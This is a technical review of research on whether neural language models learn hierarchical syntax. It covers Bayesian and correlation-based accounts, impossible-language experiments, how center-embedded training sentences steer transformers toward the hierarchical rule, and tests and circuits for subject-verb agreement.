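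Two data sets can establish only a correlation, and these two differed in their variety and their relative clauses as well as in which grammar the calculation favored. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that their transformers contain a context-free grammar or compute anything like a posterior. The calculation also does not explain why networks often learn the linear rule first, or why very deep transformers tend to miss the hierarchical one.

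### Building phrases from correlations

Unlike a Bayesian learner, which compares finished grammars, a neural network adjusts its weights a little at a time, so it needs a signal in the text that leads it towards phrases. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) argue that correlations between words can supply this signal.

They studied an artificial language called the random hierarchy model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had introduced for classification tasks. Every sequence starts as one hidden symbol at the top of a tree. At each level, production rules replace every symbol with s symbols on the level below, so after L levels the sequence has sᴸ visible tokens. With s = 2 and L = 3, one symbol becomes two, then four, then eight tokens. Each symbol has m interchangeable expansions, chosen at random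 when the language is set up, and no two symbols share an expansion.

The network sees all the tokens except the last and has to predict it. A simple way to measure whether another token helps is the correlation

C(a, b) = P(a and b) − P(a) × P(b)

where a is a token at one position and b is a token at the other. It is zero if the two are independent. Tokens that come from the same lowest-level symbol have the strongest correlations. For each extra level one has to climb to find a shared ancestor, the typical correlation shrinks by a factor of m.

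A finite training set also produces accidental correlations, whose size falls with the square root of the number of examples. A real correlation becomes visible only when it exceeds this noise. For tokens whose nearest shared ancestor is at level ℓ, that takes roughly

Pₗ = v m²ˡ⁻¹ / (1 − m/vˢ⁻¹)

examples, where v is the number of different symbols on each level and the subscript and exponent l stand for the level ℓ. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the first three thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million. Each further level requires m², or 64, times as much data.

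A learner can also use correlations to find the hidden symbols. Pairs of tokens that expand the same hidden symbol are interchangeable, so they have the same correlations with tokens elsewhere in the string. The learner can therefore group pairs by their correlations and treat each group as one unit. As a rough parallel in English, "my yak" and "your zebra" occur before the same verbs, which is a reason to put them in one category. The learner can then look for correlations between these units and the remaining tokens, and build the next level in the same way.

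Memorizing strings by counting every possible context takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the context, whereas the number needed to reconstruct the hidden symbols grows only as a power of that length. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes a related conjecture about classification, that a deep network needs on the order of mᴸ examples and a shallow one m raised to the power sᴸ. For m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, these figures are 512 and about 17 million.

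Cagnetta and Wyart's transformers improved in steps, close to the predicted amounts of data. To test whether a network had found the hidden symbols, the researchers either swapped one expansion of a hidden symbol for another expansion of the same symbol, or replaced the symbol itself. Near the predicted thresholds, the network's internal representations stopped responding to the first kind of change but still responded to the second. However, they ran this test on convolutional networks, which combine neighboring tokens in fixed groups, and they had matched those groups to the tree. The result is therefore direct evidence that a network with a suitable built-in structure can find the symbols, but only indirect evidence about transformers.

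They also tested part of the theory on real text, using Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters fell with the distance t between them, roughly as t⁻¹·⁴. The theory predicts that the length of context a model can use grows as the number of examples to the power 1/2.8, so doubling that length takes about seven times as much data. The transformers' losses leveled off as predicted. This confirms the link between the amount of data and the length of usable context, but does not show that the models had found phrases.

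### Correlation and hierarchy together

In the random hierarchy model, learning from correlations can lead to learning structure, which makes it harder to treat the two as opposites. The correlations are evidence for categories and phrases, so a learner that starts with co-occurrence can end up with a tree. A model that relies on a surface cue, by contrast, uses a correlation directly.

Short-range correlations become detectable first as training data grows, so a model with little data would have to depend on nearby words. That would fit the tendency of many networks to start with a rule such as "agree with the nearest noun", although Cagnetta and Wyart did not test agreement.

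However, their model leaves out the main difficulty in question formation. Its tree always has the same shape, so the first two tokens form a unit, as do the next two, and a learner could find the units by counting positions. In English, a subject may be two words long or ten, and the hierarchical and linear rules differ because phrases vary in length. The artificial language also has no competing linear explanation.

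### Languages that people could not learn

If language models have a bias towards human-like grammar, they should find languages with unnatural rules harder to learn. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull denied this in a 2023 newspaper essay, writing that such models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it as a native language, for example because its rules depend on counting words.

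Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. GPT-2 is an early transformer language model from OpenAI. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in an order fixed by the sentence's length. Others shuffled words only within short stretches, or reversed all or part of the sentence. Another group replaced the endings of present-tense verbs with a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural. In the control version, the marker came right after the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf"). In the others, it came four words or four tokens later, where tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads.

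The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Lower values mean better prediction. Random shuffles were hardest to predict, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then local shuffles. Unaltered English was easiest. Reversal and the counting rules affected perplexity much less, so the researchers examined how well the models predicted the markers themselves. The models did best when a marker was next to the verb, and less well when they had to count.

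The models still learned to count. To find out how, Kallini and colleagues gave a model a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the model switched to the plural marker. In all three versions, information about whether the subject was singular or plural was at the subject's position in the early layers and moved to the position just before the marker in later layers. The control model developed this solution sooner.

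Kallini and colleagues attribute the models' preference to information locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to be close together. *Language Re-generation* (2026) also treats locality as the main reason models learn some such languages more easily than others. A preference for short distances is different from a preference for phrases, and the two can conflict. A preference for short distances would make English easier to learn than shuffled English, but in "my zebra by the yaks swims" it would favor agreement with "yaks", the noun closer to the verb.

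### Counting and phrase structure

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, makes a related objection to the marker experiment. The marker is next to the verb in the control version but four words away in the counting version, so distance alone could explain the result. Both versions also keep English's ordinary rules for questions and agreement. Linguists claim that people readily learn long-distance rules based on phrases but do not learn ones based on counting. Testing this claim requires comparing a phrase-based rule with a counting rule when both move the marker away from the verb.

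Hunter suggests comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker at the end of the verb's object:

| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

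In another option, the natural version keeps the marker next to the verb, and the unnatural version places it by counting four words from where an auxiliary would stand. Both comparisons take some work to set up. For the one in the table, a program has to find the object of every verb correctly, and linguists disagree about some cases.

### The dispute over other languages

Later studies tested whether the original result holds outside English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the earlier ranking on a smaller English corpus. They then trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, so that the content was equal, and compared each natural version with versions altered by shuffling or full reversal. In 11 languages, the natural version had lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. In the twelfth, Italian,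 swapping neighboring tokens made no significant difference.

However, perplexity did not separate natural languages from impossible ones as groups. The model had higher perplexity on Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English with its words shuffled in groups of three. This is weaker evidence against a human-like bias than it may seem, because languages differ in perplexity for many reasons, and comparing each language with its own altered version controls for most of them.

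Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made that comparison and got a different answer. They altered nine languages in six ways and trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The natural version was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). It was easier than the version with neighboring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages. But it was easier than the fully reversed version in only two languages, and easier than the version with the first and third tokens of each sentence exchanged in only two.

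Some of these alterations are poor tests of a preference for phrases. Full reversal keeps every phrase together and only mirrors the tree, as Ziv and colleagues partly acknowledge. Even without it, only 26 of 45 comparisons would go in the expected direction. Their setup also differed from the earlier ones in how it split text into tokens, how much text it used and how it adjusted the learning rate. They concede that such choices could reverse the result, but argue that a real difference between possible and impossible languages shouldn't be so fragile.

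The measurements are unsettled, as a smaller experiment shows. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that reversed English was barely harder than ordinary English for LSTMs but much harder for GPT-2, whose loss was up to 2.25 times as high. On the more realistic of their two data sets, placing negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even made almost no difference to GPT-2. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so random variation could account for much of this.

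Critics have also questioned what the comparisons mean. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models learn many impossible languages about as easily as natural ones, and that the harder ones are more complex or random. A random shuffle, for example, removes information that any learner would need, whatever its bias. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that any ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary, because linguists have no agreed theory of which languages are impossible.

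### Larger models

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control.

| Model | Whole sentence in a fixed shuffled order | Part of the sentence reversed | Marker four words after the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58% | 10% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 37% | 7% | 13% |
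| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 17% | 3% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on syntax and more on meaning, which lets them learn unnatural languages nearly as well as natural ones. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens before they saw the altered English, so the results provide little evidence about the bias of an untrained network. Size also explains less than the first and last rows suggest, since among the Qwen models, which had the same amount of pretraining, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights left the gaps almost unchanged.

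The small gap for the counting rule is also hard to interpret because perplexity averages over every token, while the rule affects only the markers. A model could predict the markers badly and still have a good overall score, and Jia and colleagues report no separate score for them. Their control is again a marker next to the verb, so this experiment also lacks the comparison with a phrase-based rule that Hunter asked for.

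## Which training sentences lead to which rule

The two data sets that Ahuja and colleagues compared differed in variety and in whether they had relative clauses. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis varied these properties separately in *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (2025), the published version of *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They found that the position of relative clauses largely determines which rule a transformer learns, while the number of different sentence structures affects whether it settles on a rule at all.

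### Clauses at the end and clauses in the middle

A sentence with a relative clause at the end is right-branching, as in "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". A sentence with the clause between the subject and its verb is center-embedded, as in "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks".

In the right-branching sentence, "does" comes right after "unicorn", and "do" comes right after "dogs that". A model that had only counted which words follow "unicorn" and "dogs that" would predict both auxiliaries correctly without representing subjects at all.

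Counts of short word sequences fail on the center-embedded sentence. The second auxiliary, "do", comes right after "confuse", and the nearest noun is the singular "newt". To predict "do" rather than "does", the model has to keep track of "walruses" while it matches "does" to "newt". Counting longer sequences would be inefficient because relative clauses vary in length and the model would have to learn each one separately, while a rule that links the auxiliary to its subject covers them all.

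Some sentences with center embedding still fit the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun, though. In "my zebras that don't dance do chuckle", "zebras" is the nearest noun to "do", although three words separate them.

### Changing the statements and keeping the questions

In the question-formation data, only the statements to be copied contain center embedding. Qin and colleagues kept all the questions but varied the statements. One data set had no statements, one had only right-branching ones, and one had only center-embedded ones. They trained six-layer transformers on each set with language modeling for 300,000 steps, using the same 50 random seeds.

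Every model scored 100% on ordinary test sentences, but none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule from the two data sets that lacked center embedding. When the training data included center-embedded statements, most seeds strongly favored the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues had found that removing the copying examples lowered accuracy on questions, but they could not tell from that experiment which feature of the examples mattered. Practice at copying is evidently not enough to teach the hierarchical rule, since right-branching statements provide that practice too.

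The researchers then combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements in different proportions:

| Copied statements | Result on the generalization set |
|---|---|
| All center-embedded | strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% center-embedded, 1% right-branching | hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 1% center-embedded, 99% right-branching | 0%, the linear rule |
| All right-branching | about 25%, neither rule |

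Guessing among the four auxiliaries would give a score of 25%. McCoy and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018 and included the copied statements because a network that never saw a relative clause on a subject could reasonably learn that subjects cannot have one. The clearest evidence that right-branching data favor the linear rule therefore comes from the models trained with 1% center-embedded statements, which still moved the first auxiliary after seeing 500 statements of the kind used in the test.

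### Evidence about structure in "ambiguous" data

The questions in this data set fit both rules, but the statements alongside them provide evidence about structure. So when Murty and colleagues' transformers switched to the hierarchical rule, they were extending a pattern from statements to questions. This still requires an inductive bias, because copying a statement does not show how to turn it into a question. But that bias is weaker than a preference for hierarchy that needs no support from the data.

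In their 2020 paper, McCoy and colleagues listed two of these cues: agreement with a distant subject, and the reuse of the same phrases in different positions. They concluded that such cues were not enough for their recurrent networks. Mulligan and colleagues found that adding tense examples raised accuracy on questions by 14 percentage points, and that examples following the linear rule helped about as much as examples following the hierarchical one. The benefit must have come from something other than the added rule, and they attributed it to cues in the wider range of sentences.

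The effect of center embedding therefore depends on the learner. Qin and colleagues present training data as a neglected cause of hierarchical generalization, alongside architecture and training objective. But they used only one type of network and one objective, so they could not rank the three by importance. The effect probably also depends on agreement, since most of Yedetore and Kim's language models learned the linear rule from data that had center-embedded statements but no plurals.

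In the argument about how children learn language, center-embedded statements are a form of indirect evidence. Qin and colleagues see support for the linguist David Lightfoot's 1989 proposal that a child can learn a rule from simple examples of it if other parts of the language are rich enough. They also cite Kenneth Wexler's 1980 argument that English syntax is learnable from sentences with limited depth of embedding. The connection to Wexler is looser because the experiment varied the position of relative clauses, not their depth. In the grammar behind these data, no relative clause contains another, so right-branching and center-embedded statements are equally deep.

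### The tense task

Tense reinflection needs no separate statements, because a center-embedded sentence fits both rules if its nouns have the same number, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". The task's right-branching examples, such as "The keys to the cabinets are here", have a prepositional phrase instead of the clause.

Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded sentences in the training data from 5% to 95%, keeping the total constant, and tested the models on both center-embedded and right-branching sentences. At 5%, models from most seeds scored about at chance on center-embedded sentences and below chance on right-branching ones, which indicates that they tended to follow the nearest noun. By 50%, models from most seeds succeeded on both types.

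No training sentence contradicted the linear rule, so the center-embedded sentences must have changed the models' preference less directly. But the models may not have learned the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues had noted that, in this data set, making the verb agree with the first noun also gets every main verb right. The main-verb accuracy that Qin and colleagues report therefore can't be used to distinguish the first-noun rule from the hierarchical one.

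They also compared two types of center embedding, using 30 seeds. In the first type, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", both verbs have "keys" as their subject. In the second, such as "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", the embedded verb has its own subject, "the bear". Both types worked equally well for question formation. For tense, accuracy rose with the share of sentences of the first type, although models trained mostly on the second type still favored the hierarchical answer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that center embedding works by forcing a model to track two subjects at once, since the more effective sentences have only one.

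### Runs that settle and runs that swing

Accuracy on the generalization set rose and fell sharply during some training runs. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation, the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at test t and |T| is the number of tests, which is about 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. A run that rises from 0% to 100% has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points, whether it climbs steadily or in one jump. A run that moves up or down by 20 points at every test has a total variation of 20 points.

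In question formation, every stable run ended with a score of either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of statements. Less stable runs tended to finish further from these extremes. Mixed data made more runs unstable, and the stable ones were split between the two rules. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady throughout, so the instability did not show up in the usual measures.

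A model that applies one rule to the whole generalization set scores either 0% or 100%, so a model that scores 60% must be treating some sentences differently from others. Qin and colleagues think such a model switches back and forth between the rules. Center-embedded statements encourage it to track subjects, right-branching ones let it rely on nearby words, and the questions are compatible with both. Small changes in the weights can then change which rule the model applies without affecting the loss on questions. This agrees with the earlier finding that one network can contain a working version of each rule.

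### How many different trees the data contain

A model in a stable run can memorize its training data instead of learning a general rule. Qin and colleagues examined this by varying the diversity of the copied statements, meaning the number of distinct syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree because only the words differ. Each data set again had 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements. They counted a model as committed to a rule if it scored above 95% or below 5% on the generalization set.

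| Distinct trees among the statements | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | memorized structures, no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable | inconsistent between seeds |
| 50 or more | stable | hierarchical rule |

To check that the first group had memorized, the researchers trained models on statements with a single tree and compared that tree with those in the generalization set using tree-edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. The models followed the hierarchical rule on sentences with the same tree or a similar one, but guessed on sentences with very different trees. When models were trained on five trees, accuracy no longer depended on the distance, so these models had begun to apply the rule more widely.

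Diversity had the same effect on the linear rule. The researchers made 99% of the statements right-branching and varied the number of different trees among the remaining 1%. With few trees the models memorized, with more they became unstable, and with many they settled on moving the first auxiliary. Varied data therefore do not in themselves favor the hierarchical rule. A few hundred center-embedded statements with many different trees made the models follow the linear rule more consistently, presumably because relative clauses on subjects were now familiar.

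This helps interpret the experiment in which transformers learned the hierarchical rule from 120 sentence types but not from 12. Twelve types might have been too few for the models to learn any general rule. However, the thresholds come from a different task, and 12 would fall in the unstable range, not the memorizing range.

### Competition and delayed generalization

Qin and colleagues use these results to explain structural grokking, which Murty and colleagues reported and in which a model switches to the hierarchical rule late in training. In their account, some of the training data favor the linear rule and some the hierarchical one. If one part dominates, the model learns the corresponding rule without a gradual transition. If the parts compete, training is unstable, and a model that starts with the linear rule can switch to the hierarchical one long after its loss has flattened.

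The account explains why the switch can come late and why seeds differ. The Bayesian comparison of grammars explains neither, because it scores finished grammars on the data and ignores the course of training. Why the linear rule should come first is less clear. On the original data, all the runs fell to 0% on the generalization set around the time training loss converged, and some rose only afterwards. Competition alone would allow the opposite order. A further assumption, such as that rules about nearby words are easier to learn, would explain the observed order.

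A larger experiment by some of the same researchers also found a split between seeds, but the role of the data was less clear. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 seeds per condition for 600,000 steps, twice as long as before. When 10% of the sentences that favored one rule or the other were center-embedded, some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all of those sentences were center-embedded, some seeds still learned the linear rule. The researchers suggest that their data lacked diversity. Another possible reason is that the questions are all right-branching, so half the data still favors the linear rule even when every statement is center-embedded.

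Size also mattered, because larger models applied a rule more consistently, though not always the same rule. With 90% center-embedded statements, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some fell to 0%.

A surface cue can also displace a rule that a model has already learned. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". It chose correctly 94% of the time at step 925 but almost never by the end of training, at step 4,400. The more common "he" had displaced "she", although the evidence for "she" was still in the data. In a corpus of simple stories, where names like "Sue" often occur with "she", the rule survived in all nine runs. Replacing that evidence in the stories with counterexamples destroyed the rule, but adding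 evidence to the web text did not restore it. This rule concerns names and pronouns, not phrases, but the result shows that a learned rule can disappear while the loss curve looks normal, which is the reverse of structural grokking.

### From 72 words to ordinary text

Qin and colleagues trained models with a 72-word vocabulary on sentences generated by a small grammar. Words filled their positions at random, so the data had none of the associations that make "dogs" a better guess than "cellos" as the subject of "bark". Ordinary text has many such surface cues. It also has far more sentence structures, and most long sentences may have a unique tree, so the thresholds of 5, 20 and 50 trees do not carry over. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks.

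Results also vary between seeds in models trained on ordinary text rather than toy grammars. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten copies each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models. Some of the smaller copies never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all the copies with 160 million or 410 million weights did. Because that task has one right answer, the result does not show whether larger models would also agree on a rule when the data fit two.

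Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the closest test on natural text. They trained small models on Wikipedia text after filtering out deeply nested sentences and sentences with nouns between subject and verb. These models scored 51% to 56% on agreement with attractors, where guessing gives 50%. The score was 61% when models had a first round of training on English text in which half of the sentences were of the filtered kinds, followed by a second round without them. These results fit the view that models need evidence of structure. However, the filter removed direct examples of agreement across another noun along with the nested clauses, so the results cannot isolate the effect of center embedding.

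## What grammatical tests show about flat language models

Most language models train on unfiltered text, which contains sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule, like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A grammatical test can show whether such a model learned that rule, but not which rule it would have learned without those sentences.

### Predicting the number of a verb

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and cut each sentence off before a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM on 9% of the examples to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and kept 90% for testing so that rare constructions would be well represented.

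The network made errors on 0.83% of the test examples. A comparison network given only the common nouns made errors on 4.2%, so about 95% of the cases can be solved without knowledge of structure. The two networks differed much more on sentences with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network had an error rate of 5% to 7%, compared with 46% for the noun-only network. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6% and the noun-only network's was up to 84%.

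The network made more errors on sentences with relative clauses. In sentences with one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one introduced by a word such as "that", and 25% when that word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill." The researchers concluded that the network had learned a fair amount of syntax but relied too heavily on small grammatical words.

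They then compared four training signals:

| Training signal | What the network does | Errors on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | says whether the next verb is singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | does the same, but knows which verb is coming | 0.80% |
| Grammaticality judgment | labels whole sentences, half of them with a wrong verb form | 2.5% |
| Language modeling | predicts every next word | 6.78% |

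On the sentences with the most attractors, the language model did worse than chance. A Google language model with about a billion weights did little better than the small one, getting 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that networks needed direct training on grammar.

### Nonsense sentences

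Two years later, a study of a better-trained language model overturned that conclusion. It also addressed a problem in the earlier test, which was that a network can choose the right verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" from word meanings alone, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* by replacing each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They compared LSTM language models in four languages with a model that counts sequences of up to five words.

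| Language | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Word counts, original | Word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92% | 86% | 64% | 53% |
| English | 81% | 74% | 63% | 43% |
| Hebrew | 95% | 81% | 72% | 62% |
| Russian | 96% | 89% | 74% | 57% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only slightly above the LSTM. Both people and models made more errors as the number of attractors grew.

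Word meaning had a larger effect than the English average suggests. That average comes from only 41 original sentences in two constructions. In the one with a clause between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 90% to 69% when random words replaced the original ones. In the other, with two verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 68% to 83% because the replacement removed many words that could be either nouns or verbs. The model had learned something about structure, but in the first construction it also relied on which words tend to occur together.

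Gulordava and colleagues' English model did far better on the 2016 sentences than the earlier language models and came close to the network trained specifically on verb number. They suspected that careful tuning made the difference. Kuncoro and colleagues also reported strong agreement scores for LSTMs in 2018.

### Constructed minimal pairs

Difficult sentences are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated about 350,000 minimal pairs from templates for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. They tested agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items, which are words like "ever" that usually need a negation. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not.

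| Construction | LSTM | Word counts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, subject next to verb | 94% | 79% | 96% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| Agreement across an object relative clause | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Agreement inside an object relative clause | 84% | 50% | 78% |
| Reflexive pronoun across a relative clause | 55% | 50% | 87% |
| "Ever", simple sentence | 40% | 6% | 98% |
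| "Ever", across a relative clause | 41% | 60% | 81% |

The LSTM averaged 50% across object relative clauses, such as "that the minister likes", but it was not simply guessing, because its accuracy depended on which subjects were singular or plural. It was right 83% of the time when both subjects were singular, and only 18% of the time on sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", where the nearer noun is singular and the true subject is plural.

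Accuracy also depended on the verb. Even when the subject was right next to the verb, the model always chose correctly between "is" and "are" but reached only 60% for "swims". If the model had learned a general rule for subject-verb agreement, its accuracy would not depend so much on the verb.

These scores are old, but they show how much a result depends on the test sentences. The LSTM was the same size as the one Gulordava and colleagues used and was also trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia.

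### A few units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined how the English LSTM from the nonsense-sentence study handled agreement internally. It got agreement right 92% of the time on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", while the similar LSTM tested on the constructed pairs managed only 57% on those with prepositional phrases. The two tests used different words, which probably explains part of the gap.

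The researchers switched off each of the network's 1,300 units in turn. Only two of them, when switched off, consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to about chance. Losing the first cut accuracy from 92% to 48% when a singular noun followed a plural subject, and losing the second cut it from 87% to 54% when a plural noun followed a singular subject.

Both units use the LSTM's gates to store the subject's number. When the subject arrives, the gate on new information opens and the unit records whether the subject is singular or plural. That gate then mostly closes, while the gate on old information stays open, so "car" does not overwrite the number of "boys". The stored number raises the probability of matching verb forms when the verb is due.

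Ten other units also encode number, but they switch to the number of each new noun, so they support correct agreement only when no attractor comes between the subject and verb. Another unit stays active between the main subject and its verb and connects strongly to the two long-range units. Lakretz and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses structural information to determine how long to hold the number.

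This mechanism can store the grammatical number of only one subject at a time. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network needs to store the number of "boy" until "knows" while also storing the number of "farmer" until "watches".

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first examined 20 LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights. In every one, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on plural subjects followed by singular nouns, so training reliably produces this kind of mechanism.

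The networks made almost no errors when one subject-verb pair ended before the next began. With center embedding, they usually got the outer verb right, but when both pairs were long and the two subjects differed in number, they chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one. In a parallel experiment, 61 Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

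The LSTMs had therefore learned a procedure that gives the hierarchical answer at one level but fails when the same structure is nested inside itself. A test with only one long dependency would not have revealed this failure.

### Nested sentences in transformers

Transformers don't have to compress the earlier words into a single running summary, so they might avoid this limit. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2. On sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red", the largest was almost perfect on both verbs. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition.

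That condition had a singular inner subject between two plural nouns, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets". The models also tended to favour plural verbs, which made this combination especially hard. They stayed above chance on the outer verb. A later version of the study, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), covered eight transformers and again found a sharp drop below chance.

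In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unequal. The Italian participants had practiced on 40 sentences in each session and learned after every trial whether they were right, while the models were tested with no preparation. When Lampinen put a few example sentences in the prompt, large models handled nested structures about as reliably as people, including some deeper than those in the human experiment. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the larger model did better than people on almost all the structures.

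The exact structures and vocabulary in the prompt made little difference, so the models were not just copying a pattern from the examples. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data also suggests that people may at first do no better than chance on the hardest sentences. GPT-2's failure is therefore weak evidence about what large transformers can do. But success after prompting shows only that the model can process these sentences, not what it would do by default.

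### Agreement circuits

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues traced how subject-verb agreement develops in two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. To pass, a model had to choose both "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

The models learned this within the first 2% of training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten copies of the smaller model had a median accuracy of 97%, and the larger model scored 99%. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 92% and 95%, and the errors were on sentences with attractors.

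To find the components responsible, the researchers measured the agreement gap G, which is the logarithm of the correct verb's probability minus that of the wrong verb's. They scored a group of components by two interventions:

necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G_avg is the gap after replacing the components' values with their averages, and G_swap is the gap after replacing those values with the ones from the sentence with the other subject number. G_other is that sentence's own gap, measured with the same two verbs in the same order. If both scores are near 100%, removing the components' information destroys agreement and changing it changes the verb.

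In the finished 1-billion-weight model, 18 neurons and one attention head reached 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and amplify its number. The attention head carries that number to where the verb is due, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there. The same components had similar effects on sentences with relative clauses and on natural sentences from Wikipedia.

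The high score at step 2,000 depended on more neurons, and two other heads carried most of the information. The model switched to the final head by about step 18,000, although its accuracy barely changed. A stable score on a grammatical test can therefore hide a change in how the model produces its answers.

The circuit resembles the LSTM's number units in that a few components account for most of the model's number agreement. But Yao and colleagues traced number information from a subject whose position they already knew, so the circuit does not explain how the model finds the subject. Their main template also puts the subject first, so a model that followed the rule "agree with the first noun" would give the same answers. The circuit is also incomplete, since another head carries some of the information and the circuit fails on some sentences with an added adverb.

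Which components a circuit uses may matter less than what they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared agreement circuits extracted with words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure but had much the same function, and on average they kept 90% to 94% of the full models' accuracy.

### BLiMP and its successors

*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests a wider range of grammatical rules than agreement alone. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Linguists wrote the templates, a program generated the sentences, and crowdworkers checked the labels. A model's score is the share of pairs it passes.

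Similar tests exist for other languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes CLiMP, which has 16,000 Chinese pairs covering nine phenomena, and a German set with about 83,000 examples. Yamaguchi and colleagues use two multilingual tests of agreement. MultiBLiMP takes its pairs from natural text, and CLAMS consists of constructed sentences with attractors. The team relies mainly on CLAMS because natural sentences, though more realistic, differ in word frequency and familiar phrasing.

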